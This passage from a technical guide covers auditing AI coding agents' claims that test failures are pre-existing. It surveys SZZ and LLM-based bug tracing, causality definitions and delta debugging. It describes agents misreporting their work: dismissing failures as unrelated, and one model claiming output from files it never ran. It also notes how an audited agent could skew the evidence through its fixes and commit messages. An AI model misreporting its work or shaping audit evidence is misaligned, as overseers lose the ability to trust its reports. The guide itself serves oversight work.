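Researchers score these methods with three numbers, including precision and recall. Precision is the share of suspects that introduced the bug, and recall is the share of bug-introducing commits that appear among the suspects. In the tax example, one of the two suspects introduced the bug, so precision is 0.5. No other commit introduced it, so recall is 1.

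F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tax example has an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a method can't score well by flagging every commit. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, tested one tool that found 72% of the bug-introducing commits, but only 9% of the commits it flagged were correct, giving it an F1 of 0.16.

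If every bug has one bug-introducing commit and a method always picks one commit per bug, precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of bugs for which it picks the right commit. Most recent methods come close to this case, so an F1 of 0.8 means the method is right for roughly four bugs in five.

### Where the correct answers come from

Scoring a method requires fixes whose bug-introducing commits are already known. The largest collection comes from the Linux kernel. Since October 2013, its developers have marked fixes with a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced the bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) gathered 76,046 of these fixes. Kernel reviewers see the tag along with the rest of the change, but some tags are still doubtful. Three annotators checked 383 tags and judged that about four in five clearly pointed to the cause. Others pointed to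 the commit that first added the feature, or involved an earlier repair that had only partly worked. The annotators couldn't decide on 7% of the tags.

Rosa and colleagues searched 19.6 million GitHub commits from other projects for similar statements, in which a developer reported a fix and named the commit that introduced the bug, such as "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". Automatic rules selected 3,585 messages. Two people read each one, and the researchers kept the 1,930 that both accepted.

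A third collection covers Apache projects, which are mostly written in Java. Researchers built it by tracing several hundred bugs by hand.

The first two collections include only bugs whose cause a developer recorded. These bugs may be easier to trace than others, and their commit messages may be more detailed, which would help a language model. Scores on ordinary bugs could be lower.

### Filtering the suspects

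Most later versions of SZZ try to exclude commits wrongly identified as the source of a bug. Lyu and colleagues ran several of these versions on the Linux fixes and compared the results with what Rosa and colleagues found on GitHub projects.

| Variant | How it differs from the original | F1, Linux | F1, GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| AG-SZZ | Ignores formatting, comments and blank lines | 0.48 | 0.52 |
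| MA-SZZ | Also ignores merges and changes to file properties | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| L-SZZ | Keeps only the suspect that changed the most lines | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| R-SZZ | Keeps only the most recent suspect | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Another variant, RA-SZZ, ignores refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). It works only on Java, and an improved version had an F1 of 0.39 on the 80 Java fixes in the GitHub data.

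Ignoring formatting would rightly clear the agent that added a space to line 4, but these filters helped little, partly because there was little to remove. When the original method finds any suspects for a Linux fix, it finds only 1.76 on average. Refactoring accounts for just 6.5% of the changes that SZZ wrongly flags, according to earlier research cited in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026).

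Keeping only one suspect sometimes means discarding the right commit. On the Linux data, R-SZZ therefore lowers recall from 0.58 to 0.45, although it raises precision from 0.42 to 0.59.

The main limitation is that every variant starts from the lines the fix deleted, so the variants mostly find the same commits and miss the same ones. Rosa and colleagues examined 311 fixes on which every variant failed. In one, a developer accidentally dropped the final "else" branch while simplifying a series of conditions. The fix restored the branch but also deleted two unrelated lines, which led SZZ to the wrong commit. In another, SZZ ended at a commit that had only undone an earlier change. Running "git blame" again from just before that commit would have led to the right one.

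### Bugs that the deleted lines can't reveal

Lyu and colleagues worked out where the bug-introducing commit was for every Linux fix, including those on which the original SZZ failed.

| Location of the bug-introducing commit | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Among SZZ's suspects | 57.66% |
| Several existed, and SZZ found only some | 1.32% |
| SZZ had no suspects because the fix only added lines | 17.47% |
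| SZZ missed it because it only deleted lines | 0.47% |
| Further back in the history of the deleted lines | 4.10% |
| Elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.57% |
| Elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.21% |
| In another file | 7.20% |

Two of these failures follow from the method's design. If a fix only adds lines, "git blame" has nothing to trace. The upload test in the invoice program is likely to get such a fix, because the natural repair is to add a line that waits for the file to arrive. Many fixes for missing safety checks also only add lines. Some variants of the method trace the surrounding lines instead, which produces more suspect commits but also more false positives.

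SZZ also fails if the cause is in a different file from the fix. In one kernel case, a developer changed a constant that several files shared, and each of those files then needed a unit conversion. The developer missed one file, and the later fix added the conversion there. The commit at fault did not touch that file, so tracing the file's history could not lead to it.

The same thing could happen with the date-format failure. The agent broke the dates on printed invoices by changing a shared date function. Suppose it then fixes them by changing a line in the invoice-printing file to convert each date back. SZZ would trace the old version of that line to whoever wrote the printing code, perhaps years ago, and the defect would look inherited. The test would also pass if the agent instead restored the shared date function, but then SZZ would trace the deleted lines to the agent's own edit.

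### Using a language model to find the cause

A language model can read the fix, work out what was wrong, and look for the cause in lines the fix didn't change. *LLM4SZZ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first tests whether the model can recognize the bug. The researchers show it the code from just before and just after the fix and ask whether each version contains the bug. They know the correct answers, so a mistake shows that the model's answers about older versions would be unreliable.

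If the model passes the check, it picks out the statements that caused the bug, and the tool uses "git blame" to find the commits that last changed them. The model then reads the code before and after each commit, starting with the most recent, and selects the first commit where the bug is in the code after but not before. If the model fails the check, the tool asks it only to rank the suspicious lines, then chooses the most recent commit that changed any of the top-ranked lines.

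In a kernel example, the fix dealt with a list that one part of the program could read while another was changing it. One suspect commit had edited a line inside the faulty loop, but only to change how a message was printed. The model classified the bug as present both before and after that commit, so the tool moved on to an older commit, which had created the file and was the correct origin.

Risse and Böhme gave the task to a coding agent, Claude Code, which can search files and decide what to read next. They compared two versions of their method with earlier methods on 200 Linux fixes, 175 from GitHub projects and 243 from Apache projects. The table gives the F1 scores.

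| Method | Linux | GitHub, C and C++ | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The original SZZ scores 0.54 on Linux here rather than 0.49 because this is a small sample and a different implementation.

Every method scores lowest on the Apache projects, for at least two reasons. Apache bugs more often have several bug-introducing commits, so a method that names one of them misses the rest. The cause is also more often outside the files the fix changed (13.2% of the Apache cases, compared with 5.5% of the Linux sample). SZZ-Agent and its simpler version search only the histories of the changed files, so they can't find these causes.

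### How SZZ-Agent searches old code

In the first of its two stages, SZZ-Agent runs ordinary SZZ and gives the model the fix, along with the message and diff of each suspect commit. The model chooses the earliest suspect that introduced the bug, or answers that none did.

If the model rejects all the suspects, or SZZ finds none, the second stage begins. The tool lists every commit that changed any of the files in the fix and bisects the list, using the model's judgment in place of a test. At each step, the model gets the files as they were at the chosen commit, the versions from just before and just after the fix, and the fix's message and diff. It decides whether the bug was already present at that commit. Once about 30 commits remain, the model gets all their messages and diffs and chooses one as the bug's origin.

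Because the model only reads the code, the search works even if the old code no longer builds. The model can also detect a bug that no test could trigger in the old version. But a wrong reading misdirects the search just as a wrong test result does in ordinary bisection.

Risse and Böhme then tried stopping the binary search earlier, so that the model had more commits to choose from at the end. On 100 recent Linux fixes, F1 was 0.76 when the search stopped at 8 commits and 0.82 when the model chose from the full list. Skipping the search also cut the average cost per fix from $0.68 to $0.33. Most of the scores for stopping points in between differed by a point or two, which is too little to rank them on 100 fixes. But the results gave no sign that the binary search helped.

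This led to Simple-SZZ-Agent, which drops both the SZZ stage and the binary search. It gives the agent the fix and a folder of all the commits that changed the same files, and asks it to find the one that introduced the bug. On the 200 Linux fixes in the table, it scored 0.81, versus 0.77 for the two-stage version, probably because the agent can compare commits and revise its choice, while a binary search can't recover from an early mistake.

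The agent searches the folder of commits for a short piece of text from the fix, typically about 20 characters long, and reads only the matches. One kernel fix replaced a call to "fsleep", a function that pauses the program, because that part of the kernel must not pause in that way. The agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. Another fix only added three lines, which checked for a missing value, so SZZ had nothing to trace. The agent searched for a function name from the fix's message and found the commit that had introduced the function.

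F1 stayed above 0.80 with up to a thousand commits to search, and fell to 0.72 with more than that. An agent's session with 64 checkpoints would be well below the thousand-commit mark.

Risse and Böhme examined 13 wrong answers by hand. In four cases, the bug-introducing commit wasn't in the folder because it had changed other files. In three, the agent found the right code but mistook a commit that had modified it for the one that introduced the bug. Two answers were close to the right commit in the history, and in three cases the developers' own label was questionable. The researchers couldn't explain the last case.

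### Could the model have remembered the answers?

The kernel's history is public, so a model may have seen a fix and its "Fixes:" tag during training and could recall the answer without analyzing the code. Risse and Böhme removed the tags and commit identifiers from the material they gave the agent, and blocked its access to the internet and the original Git repository. But these measures couldn't remove what the model had already learned.

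They therefore collected Linux fixes published between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 ended. SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 on 100 of these, slightly above its 0.77 on the older fixes. If the earlier score had depended on the model having memorized the fixes, the score on the newer ones should have been lower.

The bug-introducing commits may still have been in the training data, though nobody had yet identified them as faulty. A model may also have learned more about the kernel's code than about a private company's. The check therefore doesn't show how well the method works on a project that wasn't in the model's training data.

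The freedom to search seems to have contributed more to the gain over LLM4SZZ than a stronger model did. When Risse and Böhme ran LLM4SZZ with Claude Opus 4.5, its score rose only from 0.64 to 0.65. Other models also did well with the simpler method on the recent fixes. An open model scored 0.79 at four cents per fix, and the best combination of model and agent software reached 0.86.

### Finding causes in other files

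Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSZZ*, let the model search beyond the files that the fix changed. Their agent, AgentSZZ, can use "git blame", view a commit, search the history for text that a commit added or removed, follow the history of one function, and search the whole project as it stood at any commit. It starts with the lines in the fix and widens its search if they don't lead to the bug's origin.

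In one case, the fix was in a storage device driver. Running `git blame` led to a commit that had only simplified how the driver reported events. The agent searched the rest of the kernel for the function the driver was calling, then followed its history under an older name. It correctly traced the bug to a rewrite of the event system in a shared library, made four years before the fix.

This wider search helped most with the two kinds of bug that SZZ can't handle. For Linux bugs whose cause was in another file, AgentSZZ found 43% of the bug-introducing commits, while LLM4SZZ found 16%. For fixes that only added lines, AgentSZZ found 64% and LLM4SZZ found 40%.

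AgentSZZ's overall F1 on Linux was 0.75, but this isn't directly comparable with Risse and Böhme's scores because AgentSZZ used a cheaper model and a larger set of fixes. Its developers also pooled the suspects from all the fixes before calculating precision and recall, whereas Risse and Böhme calculated them for each fix and averaged the results.

Lyu, Shi and colleagues also examined 50 wrong answers from the agent. In 24, the agent chose a plausible commit close to the right one, and in 11 it stopped at a later, related change. It reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, so an overseer can't rely on its stated confidence to catch mistakes.

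### Comparing suspects side by side

How an overseer asks a model to find the commit that introduced a bug can matter as much as what the model can read. *LLMBisect* (2025) first tested a simple procedure that showed a model one commit at a time, from newest to oldest, and stopped at the first one the model blamed. It found the right commit for only 30.5% of 200 Linux security bugs, largely because the model too often blamed whatever commit it was shown.

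Accuracy rose to 77.5% when the model first marked every commit that might be responsible and then compared them with each other. The final version compiles three lists of candidates. The first contains commits that changed the same functions as the fix, and the second those that changed the lines most relevant to the bug. The third comes from names in the fix's message, which can point to code that the fix didn't touch. The model chooses one candidate from each list and then compares its choices. Accuracy reached 91% with a majority vote over seven runs of this last comparison.

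The tool also found the right commit for 29 of the 32 kernel bugs used to test SymBisect, the symbolic-execution tool described earlier. SymBisect had found 24, but it worked from a program that triggered the crash, while this tool had the advantage of knowing the fix.

These results suggest that it is safer for an overseer to show a model the agent's edits together with older commits and ask it to choose which one caused the bug. If the overseer shows the model a single edit from the agent's session and asks whether that edit caused the bug, the model may well answer yes even when it didn't.

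### Two definitions of the bug-introducing commit

AgentSZZ and LLMBisect can trace the same bug to different commits even when both work as intended. The instructions for AgentSZZ exclude commits that merely expose or trigger an existing bug. *LLMBisect* defines a bug as existing only once something can trigger it, so if several commits contributed, it counts the last one needed as the origin.

One of its examples is a kernel function that set a pointer to null when an error occurred. This did no harm until a later commit added a line that used the pointer afterwards. The fix removed the line that set the pointer to null, so SZZ would trace the bug to the older commit that added it. Under LLMBisect's definition, the later commit introduced the bug.

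The export failure in the invoice program has the same structure, because the old pagination helper caused no failure until the agent's export used it. AgentSZZ's rule identifies the commit that added the helper as the origin, while LLMBisect's rule identifies the agent's commit. An overseer should decide which definition of origin applies before comparing a tool's answer with the agent's claim. Dividing responsibility between the two commits is a separate problem.

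The definition also affects the reference answers. The LLMBisect study checked the "Fixes:" tags of its 200 bugs against its own definition and changed 11 of them.

### When a wrong commit still gives the right verdict

An overseer doesn't always need the exact commit to tell whether a defect was introduced or inherited. If a tool traces the defect to a commit from March but the real cause was in January, the defect still predates a session in June. An error changes the verdict only if the tool's commit and the real one fall on opposite sides of the baseline.

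LLMBisect's evaluation shows how large this difference can be. It used each tool's answer to infer which kernel releases contained the bug, then compared that list with the releases that actually did. V-SZZ, a variant that traces deleted lines back to their earliest version, named the right commit for only 51% of the bugs but identified 98% of the affected releases. It usually erred by choosing a commit that was too early, so it also listed many releases that didn't have the bug.

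V0Finder, which compares the text of whole functions, made the opposite mistake. It usually chose a commit that was too recent, so it found only 37% of the affected releases. It identified the right commit for 33% of the bugs.

In an audit, a tool that traces a bug too far back will tend to label introduced defects as inherited, which excuses the agent. A tool that stops too early will tend to attribute old defects to the agent, particularly if the agent has recently edited the same code. Before using a tool to judge an agent, the overseer should test the tool on bugs known to have been introduced before or after the baseline and count the two kinds of error separately.

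### When the agent supplies the fix

All of these methods need a fix, so they can't settle a claim about a failure that nobody has repaired. If the owner of the invoice program fixes the tax function next month, the overseer can then trace the defect and check what the agent said about it in June. Over time, the overseer could build a record of how often the agent's claims were right.

The methods can also work during a session if the agent offers a repair for a defect it calls pre-existing. The overseer must first confirm that the repair makes the failing test pass, then trace the lines it deleted, starting from the snapshot just before the repair. If they lead to one of the agent's own edits, the claim needs a closer look. Tracing requires saved checkpoints, because "git blame" can't distinguish the agent's edits if they were never committed or were all saved as one commit.

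But the agent then controls much of the evidence. It chooses which lines to change, and in the date-format example that choice determines whether SZZ traces the bug to the agent or to the author of the printing code. It also writes the message explaining the fix, which models rely on heavily. On the recent Linux fixes, SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 with the message and the diff, and 0.73 with the diff alone. Removing the messages from all commits lowered LLMBisect's accuracy from 91% to 71%.

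Kernel developers usually write these messages to help reviewers, who can object to a wrong explanation. A message from an agent under audit may just repeat the claim the overseer is trying to check. The overseer could run the analysis twice, with and without the agent's message. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the agent's account.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Using a model to check another model's claim works best if the two make different mistakes. Suppose an agent is wrong about whether a defect was introduced or inherited in 20% of cases, and the judge is also wrong in 20%. If their errors are independent, the judge will confirm a true claim in 64% of all cases and a false one in 4%, so about 6% of the confirmed claims will be false. If the judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the agent, it will confirm every claim, and 20% of them will be false, the same as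 without the check.

None of these studies measured how often a judge shares the mistakes of the agent it audits. Some overlap seems likely, especially if both use the same model. They would read the same fix and the same history, and many of AgentSZZ's errors were commits that looked plausible in that context. A commit that misled the agent could also mislead the judge. A majority vote over several runs of the judge corrects mistakes that vary from run to run, but not a mistake that it makes every time.

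If the old code still runs, the overseer can use the model only to suggest a commit, then run the failing test on that commit and on its parent. The test results don't depend on either model's interpretation of the code. For a bug that no test can reproduce, the overseer can use a judge built on a different model and withhold the agent's explanation from it. It would also help to try the judge first on old bugs from the same project whose causes the developers already know.

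## Who caused the failure when new code triggers an old defect?

The export test in the invoice program fails because the agent's export uses an old pagination helper that drops the last row. Bisection would end at the edit that added the export, while tracing a repair of the helper would lead to whoever wrote the helper. Both answers are partly right because the failure depends on both pieces of code, which an overseer can show by changing each piece separately.

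### Four combinations of old and new code

The overseer first needs a repair for the helper, which the agent or anyone else can write. The overseer then prepares four copies of the program: the baseline, the baseline with the repaired helper, the agent's finished files, and the finished files with the repaired helper. Finally, the overseer checks whether each copy's export is missing a row.

| Helper | Export code | Export with a missing row? |
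|---|---|---|
| old | absent | no |
| repaired | absent | no |
| old | present | yes |
| repaired | present | no |

In the case shown in the third row, either removing the export code or repairing the helper stops the failure. Under the but-for test used in law, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The agent's export code and the helper's defect both pass this test, so each is a cause.

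In the first two rows, "no" means only that the program has no export, so the export test can't run there. The overseer can instead test the baseline's helper directly, for example by giving it three full rows and checking whether it returns three. The old helper returns two, so it was faulty before the session.

The whole test suite is also worth running on all four copies. The invoice screen relies on the old helper to drop its empty last row, so it may show a blank line once the helper is repaired. That blank line would appear in the second copy, which contains the repair but none of the agent's work. The overseer would then know that the repair had broken the screen, and that whoever repairs the helper must change the screen too.

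### When the old function is sound

Suppose the export also looks up each customer's name with an old search function. Its documentation requires the customer list to be sorted by customer number, because the function uses binary search. The agent passes it a list sorted by name, so some rows of the export have no name.

Someone could change the search function to sort every list first. The four combinations would then give the same results as before, and only the old function with the new export would fail. But the old function always did what its description promised, so the agent introduced this defect by breaking a documented rule.

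The experiment therefore shows what a failure depends on, but the overseer needs a specification to decide which code is at fault. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) makes a similar point about seat belts. If a belt breaks in a fatal crash and did not meet the legal standard, a court could judge it a cause of the death. If it met the standard but broke under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances of the accident.

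The overseer should read the baseline version of the function's description, since the agent may have edited the current one during the session. Without a description, the function's other callers give some evidence of what it was meant to do, but they can mislead. The invoice screen, for example, could wrongly suggest that every caller must add an empty last row. If the description is missing or unclear, the project's owner has to decide.

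### Causes that fail the but-for test

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when either of two mistakes is enough to cause a failure. If the agent adds a second rounding mistake to the tax function, the tax test still fails when only one of the mistakes is removed, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines an "actual cause", the cause of one particular event, in a way that handles such cases. It describes a situation using variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. For the export, let E be 1 if the export code is present, H be 1 if the helper drops the last row, and F be 1 if the export has a missing row. The equation is F = min(E, H), so F is 1 only if both E and H are. For the two tax mistakes, the equation uses max instead of min, because either mistake alone is enough to cause the failure.

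An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is a permitted variation of the situation in which the outcome depends on the event.
- The event includes nothing unnecessary. "The agent added the export and fixed a typo" is not a cause if adding the export was enough.

The hard part is deciding which variations to permit. Halpern and Pearl allow the other variables to take values they didn't actually have, as long as this doesn't interfere with the process that produced the outcome. In the tax test, if the agent had never added its mistake, the failure would depend on the old mistake, so the old mistake is a cause. Likewise, if the old mistake had been absent, the failure would depend on the agent's mistake, so that is a cause too.

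*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the definition by allowing other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the two tax mistakes together are the cause, and each is a part of it. Halpern also proves that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition, so the choice of version doesn't matter for the export test.

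### "It would have failed anyway"

An agent's mistake may also cause a test to fail before an old defect would have. Suppose the agent's export code crashes while writing the column headings, before it calls the pagination helper. Fixing the crash would not make the test pass, because the helper would then drop the last row. The agent could truthfully say that the test would have failed even without its mistake.

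In a standard example of this problem, discussed by Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although most people would call it the cause. The 2015 definition counts her throw as the cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, since the bottle then breaks only if Suzy throws.

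In the export example, the helper dropped no row during this run. If we hold that fact fixed, the failure depends on the crash, so the agent's mistake caused the failure and the helper's defect did not.

This argument requires evidence that would differ depending on which of the two causes was at work. In a shooting, Halpern notes, it could be the side on which the bullet entered the body. For a failing test, it could be a stack trace showing that the program stopped in the agent's heading code. An overseer who records only whether each test passed would not have this evidence.

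### How much responsibility each cause has

Calling something a cause doesn't say how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility. It is zero for anything that is not a cause, and otherwise it is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote could decide the result. Each voter's responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1.

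When several defects are each enough to make a test fail, N for any one of them is the number of others someone must fix before fixing that one makes the test pass. N is 1 for each of the two tax mistakes, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. For the export failure, N is 0 for both causes, so the agent's export code and the helper's defect each have a responsibility of 1. These degrees are not shares of a total. It would be wrong to say that the export failure was half the agent's fault, because it would not have happened without the agent's code.

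The degree of responsibility would be a poor basis for penalizing an agent, because the agent could reduce its responsibility for one mistake by making more. The old tax mistake had a responsibility of 1 until the agent added the second mistake, which lowered the old one's responsibility to 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. Suppose a careful agent would estimate, from the helper's description, a 2% chance that the helper drops rows. The degree of blame for using the helper is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. Once the export test fails and the agent sees that the last row is missing, the chance is close to 100%. If the agent then delivers the export without a warning, its degree of blame is close to 1.

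Blame can be calculated from what the agent knew or from what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern's example is a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Similarly, an agent that never read the search function's description has little blame if the calculation uses what it knew, but a lot if it uses what the agent could have learned by reading one sentence. The definitions leave out intentions and the available alternatives, so Chockler and Halpern don't present them as a measure of moral responsibility.

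### What to treat as given

Halpern and Pearl stress that a claim about causes is true only relative to a model, and that whoever builds the model decides what to treat as background. If they treat the helper as a fixed part of the program, only the agent's export code can be a cause. If they treat the export as given, because the owner asked for it, only the helper's defect can be a cause. Either model leaves out half of what the four combinations show.

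The owner's request also passes the but-for test, since nobody would have written the export without it. But few people would name the request as the cause of the missing row. Halpern's 2014 review addresses this by ranking situations by how normal they are. An event counts as a cause only if the alternative situation used to show its effect is at least as normal as what actually happened. Normal can mean common, or in keeping with a rule or agreement.

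Suppose the overseer ranks code that follows its description as more normal than code that doesn't, and a completed request as more normal than an ignored one. Repairing the helper makes the situation more normal and leaving out the export makes it less normal, so the helper's defect is the only cause of the missing row. Under the same ranking, the cause in the search example is the agent's unsorted list.

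The ranking mostly restates a judgment the overseer has already made by reading the specification. Halpern acknowledges that someone could rule out any cause by choosing a suitable ranking. An overseer should therefore decide what counts as normal before looking at who would benefit.

### Bugs that no commit introduced

The pagination helper was wrong from the start. Other old code is correct at first and becomes wrong when something outside the project changes. Software researchers call the first kind of bug intrinsic and the second extrinsic. The search engine ElasticSearch had an extrinsic bug in code that downloaded plugins from GitHub. The code worked for about seven months, until GitHub changed its interface, so no commit in ElasticSearch's history introduced the bug.

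Researchers looked for the origins of 116 bugs in ElasticSearch and Nova, a component of the OpenStack cloud software. They classified 21% of the bugs in Nova and 9% of those in ElasticSearch as extrinsic. At least 60% in each project were intrinsic, and the researchers could not classify some of the rest. These figures depend on their judgment, because they mostly reasoned about whether a test would have failed on an old snapshot instead of running one.

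They judged each snapshot by the requirements and outside software that applied at the time, which is a useful criterion for attribution. By this standard, the helper's defect is intrinsic because the helper never matched its description. The failure on printed invoices is also intrinsic because the agent's edit to the shared date function is in the project's history.

An extrinsic bug can also appear during a session, for example if an outside service changes its interface. The test then fails on both the baseline and the finished files. Because the failure is new, the agent should report that the service changed instead of calling the failure "pre-existing".

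### Finding changes that fail only together

Sometimes all the causes of a failure are new, but no single edit is enough to produce it. Suppose someone has repaired the helper and the export now works. In a later session, the agent makes eight edits to the export. Edit 3 writes amounts with a decimal comma, as in "12,50", and edit 6 separates the columns with commas instead of semicolons. Either change works alone, but together they split every amount across two columns, and a test that reads the file back fails.

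*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a method for such cases called delta debugging. It splits the changes into two halves and applies each half to the baseline separately. If the program fails with one half, the search continues in that half. If it passes with each half alone, the failure must need changes from both, so the method searches each half in turn while leaving the other applied. One of Zeller's examples has the same pattern as the eight edits.

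| Test | Edits applied to the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | pass |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | pass |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | pass |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5 to 8 | fail |
| 5 | 3 and 5 to 8 | fail |
| 6 | 1 to 6 | fail |
| 7 | 1 to 5 | pass |

The first two tests show that the failure occurs only when edits from both halves are present. Tests 3 to 5 identify edit 3, and tests 6 and 7 identify edit 6.

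Bisection would test the checkpoints after edits 4, 6 and 5, then identify edit 6 alone as the cause. It always adds edits in their original order, so it finds only the edit that completed the failing combination. If a different agent had made edit 3 in an earlier session, bisection would attribute the failure to the second agent.

Delta debugging finds a minimal set of edits, meaning that no smaller selection from it produces the failure. This is guaranteed only if adding more edits never removes the failure, a single set of edits is responsible, and every combination of edits can run. If two separate sets each cause the failure, the method finds one of them. The overseer can then undo that set and search again to find the other.

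The third condition often fails because an edit may need another edit that the current combination leaves out. Zeller's extended method treats the test of such a combination as unresolved and tries again with smaller groups. In an example with eight changes, three of which work only as a group, it takes 16 tests to find the one responsible. If those three changes were grouped in advance, the method would need only five of the 16 tests. An overseer can therefore save time by keeping related edits together, such as those that rename a function and update its callers.

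The basic method is about as fast as bisection when one edit is responsible. At worst, when the failure occurs only with every edit applied, it takes just under two tests per edit. Zeller used the extended version on the GDB debugger, whose new release no longer passed on settings that users entered in a separate graphical program. The two releases differed by 178,000 lines, and the tool found the one responsible change within a few hours.

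Delta debugging searches only what has changed since the baseline, so for the original export failure it would return the agent's export code but not the helper. An overseer can correct this by starting from a baseline with a repaired helper and treating the old defect as one of the changes. Neither the defect nor the export code causes a failure when added alone, so the method returns both. The experiment with four combinations is delta debugging applied to these two changes.

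### Mistakes by kernel developers

People who know a program well can also confuse the commit that exposed a bug with the one that introduced it. When Bursey and colleagues checked the commits that Linux developers had named as the causes of 200 kernel bugs, they found that 13 (6.5%) were wrong. Often, the developers had named the commit that added the assertion, or automatic check, that detected the bug. Others had named the commit that first added the feature, although the faulty code may not have existed yet.

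Automatic bisection contributes to the first kind of mistake because it often ends at the commit that added the assertion, and a developer may accept that result without fully checking it. In *Syzbot* (2023), a talk to kernel developers, Google's Aleksandr Nogikh listed among the difficulties of the company's bisection system that it can point "not to the culprit, but to the commit that surfaced the bug". He asked whether anyone could ever solve this automatically.

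For a single bug with a known repair, a program can run all four combinations, which largely settles who caused the failure. The remaining step is to decide what the old code was supposed to do.

Reverting an assertion also has a different effect from reverting the agent's export. Suppose the agent adds an assertion that each invoice has the correct tax, and it fails because of the old rounding mistake. Removing the assertion would stop the failure, just as removing the export does. But customers would still receive invoices with the wrong tax, and the owner would no longer have a warning. The overseer should find out whether the program's output was already wrong without the agent's code. If it was, the agent has only made an old problem visible, and the overseer should keep the assertion.

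### What an honest agent should report

For the export failure, "pre-existing" is only half right, and "unrelated to my change" is false. "I introduced a bug in pagination" is also false, and it would send someone to look for the defect in the wrong code. An honest report would describe the defect and the failure separately:

> The export leaves out the last row because the pagination helper drops it, contrary to the helper's description. The helper already did this before this session, but no test failed until my export used it. The export test passes with a fixed helper, but I haven't included the fix, so the export isn't ready to use.

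The agent should attach the results for the four combinations and the direct test of the helper, and name the baseline it used. Other cases need different wording.

| What the agent finds | What it should report |
|---|---|
| Its code breaks a documented rule of a sound function | It introduced the defect |
| The old function has no clear specification | The failure depends on both pieces of code, and the owner must decide which one to change |
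| An old mistake and its own mistake each make the test fail | It introduced one of the two defects, and both need repair |
| Its code crashes before an old defect takes effect | Its code caused this failure, and the old defect will cause another after the crash is fixed |
| Its new check detects an old mistake | The mistake is inherited, and the check should stay |

The agent could also make the export test pass by adding an empty last row to its own list, as the invoice screen does. It should report this as a workaround, because the helper would still drop the last row for the next caller. If someone later fixed the helper, the export would end with a blank line.

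## How can the checks be combined into an automatic audit?

Agents rarely write reports that careful, and an overseer who checked every claim by hand would soon fall behind. A program can do most of the checking. It should start with a few baseline runs, which take little compute, and use longer series of runs, combinations or bisection only for claims the baseline runs don't settle.

### The procedure

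Before the session, the audit program saves the baseline files and an image of the environment. During the session, it records every command with its output and saves a checkpoint after each edit. When the agent stops, the program saves the finished files and runs the whole test suite on clean copies of both the baseline and the finished files. It then looks up what the agent claimed about each test that failed, either in these runs or during the session.

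```
audit(test, claim):
    checked = does the log hold this test's output from a baseline run?
    old = results of 3 runs on the baseline
    new = results of 3 runs on the finished files

    if the baseline can't run the test:
        test the old code directly, then run the new code
        with and without a repair of the old code
    if results vary, or new differs from the session's results:
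        repeat on the baseline until the failure appears (29 runs at most)
    if old and new always fail, but with different messages:
        repair the old defect in both copies and run the test again
    if the claim blames a particular edit or commit:
        run the test on that snapshot and the one before it,
        and bisect if the claim is still open

    verdict = SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED or UNDETERMINED
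    return verdict, checked, and the commands, snapshots and outputs
```

A claim that a failure is pre-existing is supported if the same failure appears on the baseline. It is contradicted if the test always passes on the baseline and always fails on the finished files. Otherwise, the claim is undetermined.

Three runs on each copy make a false accusation very unlikely for a test that rarely fails by chance. For a test that fails half the time, the risk is still 1.6%, so a team with many such tests might prefer five runs on each copy, which lower the risk to 0.1%.

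The value "checked" records whether the agent had evidence for its claim. It doesn't affect the verdict, because a claim can be true or false whether or not the agent checked it. Wang and colleagues rarely found a baseline run behind a dismissed failure, so the value will usually be "no". Logs seldom contain other kinds of before-and-after evidence either. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), only 471 of the 5,439 patches in which agents had edited tests (8.7%) came with a record of a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards.

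The audit repeats the baseline run even if the log already contains one, because the agent may have tested the wrong files. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a similar mistake by GPT-5.6 Sol, which reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The audit can detect such a mismatch if it stores a checksum of the files with each command.

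### Why the audit needs a third verdict

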